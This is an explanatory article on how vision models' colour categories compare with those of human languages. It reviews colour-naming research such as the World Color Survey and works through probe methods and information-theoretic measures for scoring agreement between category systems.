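# Comparing how vision models and human languages divide up perceptual categories

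## What it means to divide up a perceptual space

Human languages divide continuous ranges of perception, such as visible colors, into a small number of named categories, and the boundaries vary between languages. English has one basic word, *blue*, for shades that Russian speakers must sort into a lighter *goluboy* and a darker *siniy*. *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) used this contrast to test whether vocabulary affects perception. Artificial neural networks that process images also respond similarly to some shades and differently to others, so researchers can ask whether a network's divisions match those of English speakers, Russian speakers, or neither.

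In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 areas of the human brain, exposed the simulation to two shades of blue and then made two copies of it. One copy learned a single label for both shades, as in English, and its activity for them was similar. The other learned a separate label for each, as in Russian, and its activity for them was distinct. A network trained only on photographs learns no labels, and its categories may not match those of any language. In a conference abstract, *Alignment and Refinement*, Gokan and Shapiro (2026) report that the first layers of the networks they compared, except for one family of designs, converged on categories centered on cyan, magenta and yellow.

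### Categories, boundaries and best examples

A perceptual category is a set of stimuli that an observer can tell apart but treats as one kind. People can distinguish nearly 2 million colors and recall about 30 color categories, according to earlier research cited in *NICE* (Parraga and Akbarinia, 2016). The core everyday vocabulary is smaller, with Briscoe counting 11 basic color terms in English and as few as two or three in the unwritten languages of many non-industrialized societies.

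A basic color term is a short, widely known color word that is not limited to particular objects and does not name a kind of another color. Hardin, in *Berlin and Kay Theory*, gives examples of words that fail: *blonde* applies to too few things, *light blue* is a compound, and many speakers do not reliably use *chartreuse*. *Scarlet* also fails because it names a kind of red. Fieldworkers need a quicker test, and Kay and Cook, in *World Color Survey*, quote the working definition that one large project gave its fieldworkers: "the smallest set of simple words with which the speaker can name any color." In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, British and Russian participants typed at least eight basic color names into an online form that rejected spaces, which kept out compounds like *light blue*.

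A category boundary is where one category gives way to the next, and it is seldom sharp. Parraga and Akbarinia had observers adjust a colored patch with a gamepad until it looked midway between two color words, and the settings varied more within a single observer than between observers. People find it easier to choose a focal color, the shade that best exemplifies a color word. Two speakers may choose the same best red but disagree about where red turns into orange. A model can therefore get focal colors right, which is the easier task, and still misplace the boundaries.

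Categorical perception is the further claim that people can more easily tell two stimuli apart when they lie on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they lie within one category, at equal perceptual distance. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes the usual test, in which a participant briefly sees a target color, then sees it again beside a distractor and has to pick the original. English speakers do better when the pair straddles the boundary between green and blue, and speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better when it straddles a boundary between their own color words. Equal distance matters because colors that are further apart are easier to tell apart even without a boundary between them.

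### Color chips and color distances

Most research on color naming uses a standard set of chips from the Munsell system, which describes a color by its hue, lightness and saturation. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) explain in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* that Albert Munsell calibrated the steps by experiment so that they would look equal. Of the set's 330 chips, 320 combine 40 equally spaced hues with 8 levels of lightness, each at the highest saturation available for that combination. The other 10 are neutral, running from white through gray to black. The World Color Survey used the chips to record color naming in 110 unwritten languages. According to Kay and Cook, fieldworkers showed speakers the chips one at a time and asked for a name, then laid out the whole palette and asked for the best example of each word.

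The chips form a flat map, with hue running across and lightness running down, and each color word covers a region of it. Because every colored chip has the maximum saturation for its position, the map contains almost none of the dull, grayish colors that fill the inside of the color range. The maximum also varies from chip to chip, so some neighboring chips differ more than others.

Vision models take images as input, so an experimenter has to turn each painted chip into an image. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, rendered each chip both as a flat patch and as a shaded sphere. For one model trained on images and captions, the correlation with a graded model of human color naming rose from 0.40 with the patches to 0.56 with the spheres. The colors were the same, so a low score on flat patches may partly reflect how little they resemble photographs.

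The image stores each color in RGB, as three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, that tell a screen how much red, green and blue to show. W3C's *CSS Color Module Level 4* (2022), the web's color standard, gives the formula for converting these numbers to light. For a stored value *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1 and above a small threshold, the amount of light is ((*c* + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, so a stored value of one half produces about a fifth of the full light. Distances between RGB codes do not match the differences people see, and converting the codes to hue, saturation and lightness (HSL) does not fix this. Verou points out that yellow and blue have the same lightness in HSL.

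The international lighting commission, the CIE, designed CIELAB in 1976 to bring distance closer to perceived difference. Its coordinates are lightness (L), a scale from green to red (a) and a scale from blue to yellow (b). To convert an RGB color, a program undoes the screen's encoding, computes three standard measures of the light called X, Y and Z, adjusts them to a reference white, and compresses them with cube roots. Bouman (2025), in *Perceptually Uniform Color Spaces*, gives an approximate version, in which X₀, Y₀ and Z₀ are the values for white:

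L = 100 ∛(Y/Y₀)

a = 500 [∛(X/X₀) − ∛(Y/Y₀)]

b = 200 [∛(Y/Y₀) − ∛(Z/Z₀)]

The distance between two colors, ΔE, is the square root of the summed squares of their differences in L, a and b. A ΔE of 1 corresponds to a just noticeable difference, according to SPIE's *Colorimetry*.

Equal distances in RGB can be very unequal in CIELAB. Adding 50 units of red to pure green, RGB (0, 255, 0), shifts the color by 50 units in RGB, and so does adding 50 units of red to black. Under the full CIELAB formula, which treats very dark colors separately, the two greens are about 3 units apart, while black and the dark red are about 28 apart. An experimenter who spaced colors evenly in RGB could easily mistake the second, much more visible step for a category boundary.

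Lilley's *Better than Lab* reports that CIELAB overstates differences between highly saturated colors and distorts hue in the blue region, so that a blue that should fade to gray passes through purple. Both faults matter here because the Munsell chips are as saturated as possible and the Russian boundary runs through the blues. A later distance formula, ΔE 2000, corrects many of the errors.

A color space suited to testing people may not suit a network, because the network receives colors as RGB values. For this reason, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, took their test hues from the edges of the RGB cube. This minimizes distortion of the network's input, but the steps between hues look uneven to people.

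### Reading categories from a network

An image of 224 by 224 pixels enters a network as 150,528 numbers. The first layer computes many weighted sums of these numbers and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as setting negative results to zero. Each later layer does much the same to the output of the layer before it. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the output the designers want, such as a high score for "lemon" when the image shows a lemon. At every layer the image is represented by a list of numbers, called the layer's activity, and no number in the list is labeled in advance with a color name such as "red". Two colors count as similar at a layer if their lists are similar.

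Researchers therefore need a way to read the list, and the most common is the linear probe. They keep the network's weights fixed, record one layer's activity for many images, and train a simple classifier on those recordings. The classifier multiplies each recorded number by a weight, adds up the products for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. Because such a simple classifier can compute little on its own, its success is evidence that the layer already holds the information in an accessible form. The probe does not show whether the network uses that information for its own task.

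A probe can also introduce the categories it seems to find. A probe trained on human color names will learn those names as well as the network's activity allows. Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, reduced this risk by training probes only to spot a differently colored shape among four, with colors drawn at random from RGB. Five separately trained probes for each layer gave nearly identical categories, so random variation in probe training explains little of the result. Scores for agreement with human categories still need a baseline, because Akbarinia matched 68% of those categories without a network, by assigning each chip to the nearest focal color in RGB.

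Networks also differ in what they learned from. Vision-only models train on images without text, while vision-language models train on images together with text. The best-known vision-language model, OpenAI's CLIP, has one part for images and another for captions, which are trained together to match each image with its caption. Human culture can influence vision-only models too, because many of them learn from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.5 million photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 kinds of object. Training on those labels favors color differences that help to tell one kind of object from another, such as a lemon from an orange, so human concepts affect which color differences are useful to the model even though the training uses no color words.

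Some vision-only models learn without labels. Igali and Shamoi compared eleven encoders, or image-processing networks. Five had learned from text and two from ImageNet's classes. Of the other four, two had learned to fill in hidden parts of images and two to match the output of another copy of the same network. These four come closer to being free of human concepts, though people still chose what to photograph and which photographs to collect. A finding about "vision-only" models therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers used.

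### Discriminating, grouping and naming

Saying that a model "sees colors as people do" can mean at least three things: that it can tell two stimuli apart, that it groups distinguishable stimuli as people group them, or that it gives them the names people give. Research on brain damage shows that people can lose one of these abilities while keeping another. *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming of secondary but not primary colours* describes patients with semantic dementia, a progressive loss of conceptual knowledge, who could still discriminate similar colors but had trouble grouping different ones into categories. De Vries and colleagues cite a patient whose color naming had failed but whose color categorization was intact. This patient tried to work out the names from objects, reasoning that the color of blood must be red.

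Akbarinia's experiments test discrimination, grouping, and naming in networks. The training task, finding the odd color among four, tests discrimination. To test grouping, Akbarinia showed the trained probe two copies of a test color together with two different focal colors, such as the best blue and the best green. These trials have no correct answer. If the probe picks the green as the odd one out, the trial counts as a vote for grouping the test color with blue. Akbarinia repeated this for all 28 pairings of eight color categories, with 2,904 shapes and with the focal colors in both positions, for a total of 162,624 trials per test color. To test naming, Akbarinia gave CLIP an image and eight sentences of the form "This is a red shape", one for each color word, and took the sentence that CLIP rated most probable.

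Because people supplied the eight focal colors, the grouping test can reveal where a network draws the line between blue and green, but it cannot reveal a ninth category or show that the network has only five. In naming tests, a vision-only model has no words of its own, so any names it produces are ones an experimenter put into the readout. Success at one level also settles little about the others. A model that had learned from English captions might call both Russian blues "blue" even if its inner layers kept them in separate groups, and its answers alone would not reveal the separation.

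These distinctions matter to anyone who supervises a model through human words, whether by giving it instructions, checking its descriptions or monitoring its internal activity for a named concept. Each method assumes that a word covers the same cases for the person and the model. This assumption tends to hold in the cases people are most likely to check. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested five models on 957 color samples and found that accuracy was high on prototypical colors but markedly lower on the wider set. A supervisor who tested a model on a fire engine and a lemon would probably find nothing wrong, but would learn little about how it names a reddish brown.

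## What color vocabularies share across languages and where they differ

Languages place color boundaries differently, so they don't provide a single human standard for judging a model's boundaries. English has separate words for green and blue, while most languages in the World Color Survey have one word for both. The modern debate over how deep such differences go began in 1969, when the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay published *Basic Color Terms*.

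### Eleven categories and an order of appearance

Berlin and Kay studied 20 languages, among them Arabic, Japanese and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. According to Kay and Cook, each speaker first listed the basic color terms of their language with no colors in view. The researchers then showed the speaker a board of 329 Munsell color chips and asked them to mark every chip that each term could name. Finally, the speaker pointed out the best example of each term.

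Berlin and Kay concluded from these maps that all languages draw their basic color terms from the same eleven categories, which English speakers call black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray. They also concluded that languages gain these terms in a partly fixed order. In a language with only two terms, one covers white, red and yellow, and the other covers black, green and blue. A third term separates white from red and yellow. Next, in either order, one term separates red from yellow and another separates black from green and blue. A sixth term separates green from blue, brown comes next, and pink, purple, orange and gray come last.

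In this sequence, each new term up to the sixth splits an existing category and leaves the existing boundaries in place. One set of categories refines another if it only splits the other's categories and keeps all of its boundaries. If languages differ mainly by refinement, then English adds a boundary between green and blue that a language with one word for both lacks, but their other boundaries fall in the same places. A vision model could go wrong by missing a boundary or by putting one where no language has it.

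Anthropologists attacked Berlin and Kay's evidence at once. Kay and Regier (2003) list the faults in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*. Of the 20 languages, 17 were written languages of industrialized societies, most had only one speaker in the sample, and all the speakers also knew English. Berlin and Kay had also judged by eye whether the categories lined up, and people readily see clusters in randomly scattered points. The anthropologist John Lucy objected that the investigator decides which "color" a foreign word counts as, so the procedure guarantees that universals will be found.

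### The World Color Survey

Berlin, Kay and colleagues began the World Color Survey in 1976 to address these criticisms. They reached speakers of unwritten languages from 45 families through SIL International, a network of missionary linguists. Fieldworkers tested speakers in their own communities, an average of 24 per language, and looked for people who spoke no other language.

The procedure also changed so that speakers named the chips one at a time, in a fixed, scrambled order, and the fieldworker worked out the basic terms from their answers. Previously, speakers had listed their color words in advance and seen the whole board while naming. Outlining a category on a board can make it look neat, but speakers who see the chips one at a time may name neighboring chips inconsistently, which shows where a boundary is vague.

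The data are public, and each line of the naming file gives a language, a speaker, a chip and a word. A few languages, such as Amarakaeri in Peru, have only six speakers in the data. Joe and Gooyabadi (2021), in *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*, left out four languages because of collection or transcription problems, leaving 2,552 people and 106 languages. Researchers must also decide which words count as part of a language's color vocabulary. *Symmetry in category systems across languages* counts a word if at least 60% of a language's speakers used it for the same chip. A stricter threshold would give some languages fewer categories, which would change what a model is compared against.

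### A statistical test of universality

Kay and Regier used the survey to calculate how similar color vocabularies are across languages, which researchers had previously judged by eye. They reasoned that if languages place their color words independently, rotating each language's vocabulary around the hue circle by a random amount should not make the vocabularies less similar.

They began by reducing each word to a point. For every speaker, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of all the chips that the speaker gave that name. They averaged these points across speakers to get the word's center, and then replaced the center with the most similar chip on the board. Next they measured how far the centers of different languages lay from one another:

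D = Σ (over languages *l* and *m*) Σ (over words *c* in *l*) min (over words *d* in *m*) distance(*c*, *d*)

D is the sum of the distances from each color term in each language to the closest term in every other language. A low D means that terms from different languages cluster. If one language has two terms whose nearest neighbors in another language are 5 and 12 units away, that comparison adds 17 to D.

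A low D alone is weak evidence that languages' color words align, because any two vocabularies that spread their words over the same color space will have some words close together. Kay and Regier built 1,000 artificial surveys for comparison. In each, they rotated each language's word centers around the lightness axis by its own random angle, then moved each center to the nearest chip. Rotation keeps the spacing between words within a language but removes any alignment between languages. The real survey had a lower D than all 1,000 artificial ones.

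Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2015), in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, report that the artificial surveys were on average 1.14 times as dispersed as the real one. Languages share a pattern beyond reasonable doubt, but their color vocabularies can still vary a good deal within it.

Kay and Regier then asked whether industrialization had spread the similarities that Berlin and Kay saw. They measured the distance from each term in the survey to the nearest term in each of Berlin and Kay's 20 languages, and again the distances were smaller in the real data than in any of the 1,000 rotated versions. The result held when they removed Ibibio, Pomo and Tzeltal, the three languages in the older sample that were unwritten and came from nonindustrialized societies. On average, 153 individual speakers' category centers fell on each chip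 at the center of one of the eleven English terms, compared with 61 on each of the other chips.

One of the remaining mismatches is a common location for color-word centers between English green and English blue, where a word that covers both would have its center. The survey's red and yellow centers also sit slightly away from the English ones, probably because almost none of these languages has separate words for pink and orange, so their words for red and yellow include those shades.

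The rotation changes hue but not lightness, so the test shows that languages share divisions of hue in particular. It compares the centers of the regions that words cover, though words with the same center can cover regions of different extent. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* (Xiao, Kavanau and colleagues, 2011) describes an analysis by Lindsey and Brown that used the full extents. Lindsey and Brown recorded each speaker's use of a word as a list of 320 ones and zeros, one per colored chip, and had a program sort the lists by similarity into a chosen number of groups. With two groups, the program separated warm colors, mainly reds and yellows, from cool ones, mainly greens and blues. With three to ten groups, no group's region crossed the boundary between warm and cool. Speakers of the same language also disagreed most about the names of colors near that boundary.

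Xiao and colleagues linked the warm-cool line to the responses of cones, the light-sensitive cells in the retina. For each of 320 chips, they calculated how strongly it would excite the long-wavelength and middle-wavelength cones, which do most to distinguish reds from greens, compared with a gray chip. Which of the two responses was relatively higher predicted the chip's side of the line in 304 cases. The corresponding signal from the short-wavelength cones predicted it in only 196. The warm-cool line is therefore the strongest candidate for a color boundary that all humans share, although some languages have words that cross it. The 2009 revision of Berlin and Kay's sequence allows for words that cover both yellow and green, which the original did not.

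### Do vocabularies divide color space well?

In 2007, Regier, Kay and Khetarpal offered an influential explanation for this shared pattern, proposing that languages tend toward divisions that group similar colors and separate dissimilar ones. In CIELAB, the survey's chips form a lumpy surface, with saturated reds and yellows bulging outward and blues and greens lying further in. This unevenness makes some boundary positions better than others, whereas on a perfect sphere a good division could be rotated any way and still be just as good.

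Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, set out the measure. The similarity of two chips at a CIELAB distance *d* is

sim = exp(−0.001 *d*²)

which gives 0.90 at a distance of 10, 0.41 at 30 and 0.08 at 50. The score W of a division adds sim for every pair of chips in the same category and 1 − sim for every pair in different categories. Two chips 10 units apart thus add 0.90 if they share a category and 0.10 if they do not, while two chips 50 units apart add 0.08 together and 0.92 apart.

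No computer can check every way of dividing 330 chips into categories, so Regier, Kay and Khetarpal searched for divisions with a high score, W. They sorted the chips at random into three, four, five or six categories, then moved one chip at a time to whichever category raised W most, until no move raised it further. They did this from 20 random starts and kept the best result. The resulting maps closely resembled those of some languages in the survey. Baronchelli and colleagues point out that many other languages did not resemble them much, but distorting a language's actual division often lowered its score. This matters more than the resemblance because it suggests that even the unusual languages' divisions score fairly well compared with similar alternatives.

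Jraissati and Douven reproduced the maps up to six categories and then tried eleven, the number of basic terms in English and French. The result was very different from French. It had no red category, because the colors that French speakers call *rouge* were split between orange and a dark purple. It had separate categories for cyan and teal, which French speakers divide between *vert* and *bleu*, and three categories in the purple region where French has two. Results for seven to ten categories were mixed. Jraissati and Douven conclude that additional factors matter as vocabularies grow.

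Even with three categories, their search often produced a yellow-green category in place of red, at only a slightly lower score. The shape of color space appears to narrow the choice to a handful of good divisions, but not to one. A network with a cyan category might therefore be dividing colors sensibly by the distances between them, even though it would do badly in a comparison with French.

The French standard depended partly on a choice about which words to count as basic color terms. An earlier study had identified basic terms by agreement among speakers, which admitted *bordeaux* and *saumon*, the colors of wine and salmon. Jraissati and Douven removed both because they fail Berlin and Kay's criteria.

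Distances between colors also don't account for which colors people need to talk about. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* combines these distances with that need. In *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, Ratnasingam, Piantadosi and colleagues found that speakers of all 110 languages studied can communicate warm colors better than cool ones.

### Boundaries that follow the language

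The languages that least fit the shared pattern matter when testing a vision model, because the model might match one of them instead of English. Berinmo, spoken in Papua New Guinea, has five basic color terms. One covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another covers parts of green, yellow and orange. The second term crosses the English boundary between yellow and green, which also separates warm colors from cool ones, so English does not simply divide Berinmo's categories more finely.

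Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, tested how Berinmo speakers name and remember colors. After correcting for response bias, they found that the supposedly universal focal colors were no easier to recognize than other colors. Categorical perception appeared only at the color boundaries of each group's own language.

Kay and Regier (2007), in *Color naming universals*, reply that relativists conflate two questions, whether local convention largely determines color naming and whether differences in naming bring matching differences in thought. A language could follow worldwide tendencies in naming while its speakers' memory followed that language's own boundaries. Kay and Cook summarize statistical comparisons with the rest of the survey, and these partly support the reply. Berinmo fit the general tendencies, while a few languages that nobody had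 cited as exceptions did not.

Other differences are mostly in how finely languages divide the same range of colors. Zuni, spoken in New Mexico, uses one word for both yellow and orange. Italian and Russian divide blue more finely than English does. *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* gives *azzurro* and *blu* as the two Italian words for what English speakers call blue. Such cases also challenge the limit of eleven categories. *Color categories* reports perhaps twelve basic terms in Russian, and far greater diversity among secondary terms such as *scarlet* or *turquoise*.

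### Differences between speakers of one language

Speakers of the same language may not share a single color vocabulary. Lindsey and Brown (2009), in *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity*, compared 2,367 individuals from the survey. Their naming patterns fell into between three and six types, or motifs, each using a subset of the same eleven terms. The same motifs appeared in unrelated languages around the world, and most languages had more than one. Two speakers of the same language could therefore differ in the same way as two languages do. For example, one might use a single name for green and blue while the other used separate names.

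Lindsey and Brown had to choose how many groups their program should look for. Joe and Gooyabadi devised a method that requires neither that choice nor any translation of color words. They describe each speaker by recording, for every pair of adjacent color chips, whether the speaker gave both the same name. A researcher could describe a network in the same way and place it among the human speakers, even if it used none of their words.

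The Hadza, nomadic hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, are an extreme case of sparse and varied color naming. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) report in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* that the average speaker named only about half of 23 color tiles. "Don't know" was the most common answer, and across speakers each tile received an average of about eight different names. Yet in 74% of the cases where a speaker used one word for a set of tiles, the whole set fell within one of the categories that recur across the world's languages. All of these categories were present in the community as a whole, though no single speaker had them all.

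Some of that 74% would arise by chance, since a word that a speaker applies to only one or two tiles will often fit inside a single category. Witzel (2016) objected in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms* that the tiles varied greatly in saturation, so the pattern might reflect how vivid they were. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed that speakers named vivid tiles more often and agreed more about them. They replied that vividness cannot explain which tiles went together, because 58% of the sets spanned a wide range of saturation while generally keeping to a narrow range of hue. Their argument about grouping is convincing, but they also concede that how much agreement a researcher finds depends on how saturated the test colors are.

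In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name 18 shades in Kazakh, Russian or English, using any words they liked. The shades were reds, yellows and greens at three levels of saturation and two of intensity. Participants gave the expected name in 74% of answers for the most saturated shades and in 25% for the least saturated.

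How often people gave the expected name also varied by hue, from 66% of answers for shades designed as green to 46% for reds and 39% for yellows. Answers for yellow depended most on intensity. At high saturation, 94% of answers for the light shade were *yellow*, compared with only 20% for the darker one, for which people used words such as *brown* and *mustard*.

The ranking depends partly on which color terms count as separate categories. Toganas and colleagues counted *lime* and the Russian *salatovy*, a light green whose name comes from the word for lettuce, separately from green. Counting them as greens would raise green's score from 66% to 83%. About 71% of the answers were in Russian and only 6% in Kazakh, so the experiment provides little evidence about differences between the languages. Its finding on saturation is more useful to testers, because the World Color Survey used only the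 most saturated chips. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation*, note that such colors are uncommon in people's surroundings. A model that agrees with the survey may still categorize the duller colors that fill most photographs differently from people.

### Perception, convention and history

Universalists can point out that speakers of unrelated, unwritten languages, many with little outside contact, put their color words in similar places, and that the most widely shared division follows a signal from the eye. They can also cite Kay and Cook's report that the best examples of color categories cluster more tightly across languages than the categories' centers do. This counts against the relativist claim that languages draw boundaries by convention and that speakers then take the middle of each category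 as its best example, since best examples would then vary between languages about as much as centers do. The average best red or best green shifts slightly between languages, but by much less than the choices of speakers of the same language differ.

Gong and colleagues support the universalists with a simulation. They had simulated speakers develop color words by talking in pairs about 2,734 color samples, spaced according to how different they look to people. In other runs, they scrambled these distances by rotating each sample's hue at random. Vocabularies from the scrambled samples were 1.4 to 1.6 times as dispersed as those from the unscrambled samples, and only the unscrambled samples produced best examples like those in the survey. Gong and colleagues call this decisive evidence that perception is the main cause and culture an auxiliary one. The simulation shows that perception could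 be enough to produce the shared pattern, but not how much of the difference between actual languages comes from trade, dyes or contact with neighbors, because its speakers had none of these.

The strongest relativist objections concern the survey's task itself, which used color chips detached from any object. *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms*, a study of a Papua New Guinean language, disputes the assumption that every language treats color as a single domain and has names for all of it. Wierzbicka (2008), in *Why there are no ‘colour universals’ in language and thought*, adds that many languages have no word for "color", so their speakers cannot ask what color something is. Some researchers think certain words in Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines, describe dryness and freshness as much as hue. A clustering test cannot detect this because it represents each word only by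 the chips people chose for it. A model could therefore match a Hanunóo map of the chips without sharing the concept behind it.

Baronchelli and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that a weak perceptual bias and historical accident together shape color vocabularies. In their simulation, speakers start with no color words. Two of them look at a few colors, one names a color, the other guesses which one, and both adjust their vocabularies based on the result. The simulation uses only one fact about human biology, the smallest difference in hue that people can notice at each wavelength. Across many simulated communities, vocabularies clustered much as real languages do. Individual communities could still drift far from the common pattern because early chance choices became conventions.

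This moderate view fits the survey best. It explains why the color categories of the 110 languages are reliably, but only modestly, more alike than rotated versions of them, and it is compatible with Berinmo's categories. No single map of color categories represents all human languages, so anyone testing a vision model has to choose a standard that suits the question.

### Choosing a standard for a model

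A test of whether a model will understand its users should use their language as the standard. The usual map gives each color chip its most common name, which hides how many speakers agreed. Joe and Gooyabadi's software also draws maps that show how strongly a group agrees on each boundary, and a tester can use these to avoid penalizing a model over chips that speakers disagree about. A good match shows that the model divides colors as speakers of that language do, but not why. The model might have learned English categories from English captions or arrived at them through the structure of the images.

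Comparing a model with the full range of languages tests whether any known community divides colors as the model does. With 110 languages to choose from, one may fit well by luck. To guard against this, a tester can rotate the model's categories around the hue circle many times, as Kay and Regier rotated languages, and check that the rotated versions' best matches are worse. The comparison should also use languages with about as many color terms as the model has categories. A model that passes divides colors in a way that people could, though perhaps not in a way that any of its users would recognize.

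A tester can instead score a model only where languages largely agree, such as on the colors around the common best examples and on the line between warm and cool colors. Errors here are the most serious, because few languages group these colors the way the model did. A good score is less informative, because Akbarinia's baseline matched most human categories without using a network.

The three standards can give different results for the same model. A model that groups green with blue fails against English, but most of the survey's languages group them too, and the model still keeps warm and cool colors apart. A model that splits blue in two also fails against English and does well against Russian, but it would match few of the survey's languages, which often have fewer basic terms than English. A model that put bright reds and bright greens in one category would probably fail by all three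 standards, so a tester could say that it differs from people in general, not only from English speakers.

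## Measuring how far two sets of categories agree

After choosing a human standard, a tester needs a number for how closely a model's categories match it. The most obvious measure, the share of colors that the model and the language put in corresponding categories, can rank models in a misleading order. In an example with eight equally common hues, numbered in order around the hue circle, Language A has two categories, 1–4 and 5–8. Model B also has two, but it draws one boundary one hue later, giving 1–5 and 6–8. Model C keeps both of A's boundaries and adds another, giving 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8.

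### Matches and shared information

To count matches, the tester pairs each model category with at most one of the language's categories, so that the pairs share as many hues as possible. B matches A on 7 of 8 hues (87.5%), all except hue 5. C matches A on only 6 of 8 (75%), because A's second category can pair with 5–6 or 7–8 but not both. B scores higher even though B has a misplaced boundary and C does not.

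Letting several model categories count toward one human category would raise C's score to 100%. It would also give 100% to a model D that puts each of the eight hues in its own category and so doesn't group any hues together.

Measures from information theory handle differing numbers of categories better. They start from entropy, the average uncertainty about which category a randomly chosen item belongs to. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If p(a) is the share of items in category *a*, then

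H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

A has two equal categories, so its entropy is 1 bit. B's categories are unequal, so its entropy is slightly lower, at 0.95 bits. C's entropy is 1.5 bits.

Conditional entropy, written H(A|B), is the uncertainty that remains about an item's category in A when its category in B is known. It is the average entropy of A's categories within each of B's categories, weighted by the size of B's categories. B's category 6–8 lies wholly inside one of A's, so it leaves no uncertainty. B's category 1–5 contains four hues from A's first category and one from its second, which leaves 0.72 bits. This category holds five of the eight hues, so H(A|B) = ⅝ × 0.72 = 0.45 bits.

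Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one grouping reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

For A and B this is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 bits. Normalized information distance (NID) turns it into a distance between 0, for identical groupings, and 1, for groupings that reveal nothing about each other:

NID = 1 − I(A;B) / max(H(A), H(B))

B's distance from A is therefore 1 − 0.55/1 = 0.45. Knowing an item's category in C also tells you its category in A, so H(A|C) is 0, the mutual information is the full 1 bit, and C's distance from A is 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33. NID therefore ranks C as closer to A than B is, which reverses the ranking from counting matches. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) uses 1 − NID to score how well language models' color categories match human ones.

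| Model | Hues matched | NID from A | H(A\|model) | H(model\|A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: 1–5, 6–8 | 87.5% | 0.45 | 0.45 bits | 0.41 bits |
| C: 1–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 75% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| D: each hue separate | 25% | 0.67 | 0 | 2 bits |

### Telling a split from a moved boundary

NID alone doesn't show how a model's categories differ from a language's. D is further from A than B is, even though D crosses none of A's boundaries and B crosses one. The two conditional entropies distinguish these cases. If H(A|model) is 0, the model refines the language, so each of its categories translates into a single word. If H(model|A) is 0, the language refines the model, which has merged categories that speakers keep apart. A moved boundary, like B's, makes both entropies positive.

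A model that puts light and dark blue in separate categories can still name both shades correctly in English if both categories are labeled "blue". Relabeling B's categories can't make them match A's, because B's first category mixes hues that speakers of A call by different names.

Both values can also be positive when no boundary has moved. Suppose a language groups hues 1–2, 3–4 and 5–8, and a model groups 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The model has merged the language's first two categories and split the third, and each conditional entropy is 0.5 bits. A tester who gets two positive values therefore has to check each model category to see whether it contains only part of one human category along with some of another.

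Some studies use a related measure, variation of information, which is H(A|B) + H(B|A). It is 0.86 bits for B and 0.5 bits for C, so C is again closer to A, but the sum doesn't show which term accounts for the difference.

These calculations assume that all speakers of A agree about every hue. Real speakers do not, so in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) recorded how often speakers of each language used each word for each chip. They used gNID, a generalized form of NID for categories with soft edges, to compare these frequencies. Ordinary NID would make a language appear to be some distance from itself, because two speakers chosen at random will often disagree about a chip that 60% of speakers call blue and 40% call green.

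### How much agreement chance produces

Any two groupings of the same colors will share some information by chance, and the amount depends on the number of categories. Shuffling the eight hues among B's categories, while keeping the category sizes at five and three, gives an average of 0.12 bits shared with A. Shuffling C gives 0.27 bits, only because C has three categories. One in seven shuffles of B matches A as well as B itself does, so B's 87.5% match with A is weak evidence that they agree by more than chance. For C, one shuffle in 35 matches A as well as C itself does.

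Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, showed the problem on a larger scale. They fixed a "true" grouping of between 30 and 2,000 items, then generated 10,000 random groupings for each possible number of categories. The average score on a normalized version of mutual information rose steadily with the number of categories, even though every generated grouping was random. The effect was strongest with few items per category. A random grouping with seven categories was therefore more likely to get the higher score than a random one with three.

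The standard correction rescales a score so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1:

adjusted score = (score − expected score) / (maximum score − expected score)

The expected score is the average over shuffles that keep every category the same size. For mutual information, with the larger entropy as the maximum, the corrected score is (0.55 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) = 0.49 for B and (1 − 0.27) / (1.5 − 0.27) = 0.59 for C. D gets 0 because each of its categories contains only one hue, so every shuffle refines A as perfectly as D does. The widely used adjusted Rand index applies the same correction to the number of pairs of items on which two groupings agree, and it gives 0.49 for B and 0.70 for C.

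*FastAMI* (2023) notes that, even with this correction, adjusted mutual information favors groupings with more categories when all of them are compared with the same fixed reference. This is the case when several models are compared with English, so a tester should be wary of a small lead by the model with the most categories.

Shuffling is also too easy a comparison for color, because it scatters a category's members all over the color range, whereas almost any sensible system gives neighboring shades the same label. A tougher baseline groups colors by distance alone. Jraissati and Douven built one to judge how well their computed eleven-category division of color space fitted French. They picked eleven random points in CIELAB, assigned each of the 330 chips to the nearest point, and repeated this 1,000 times. They did the same with six points to compare with the fifteen languages in the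 survey that have six color terms.

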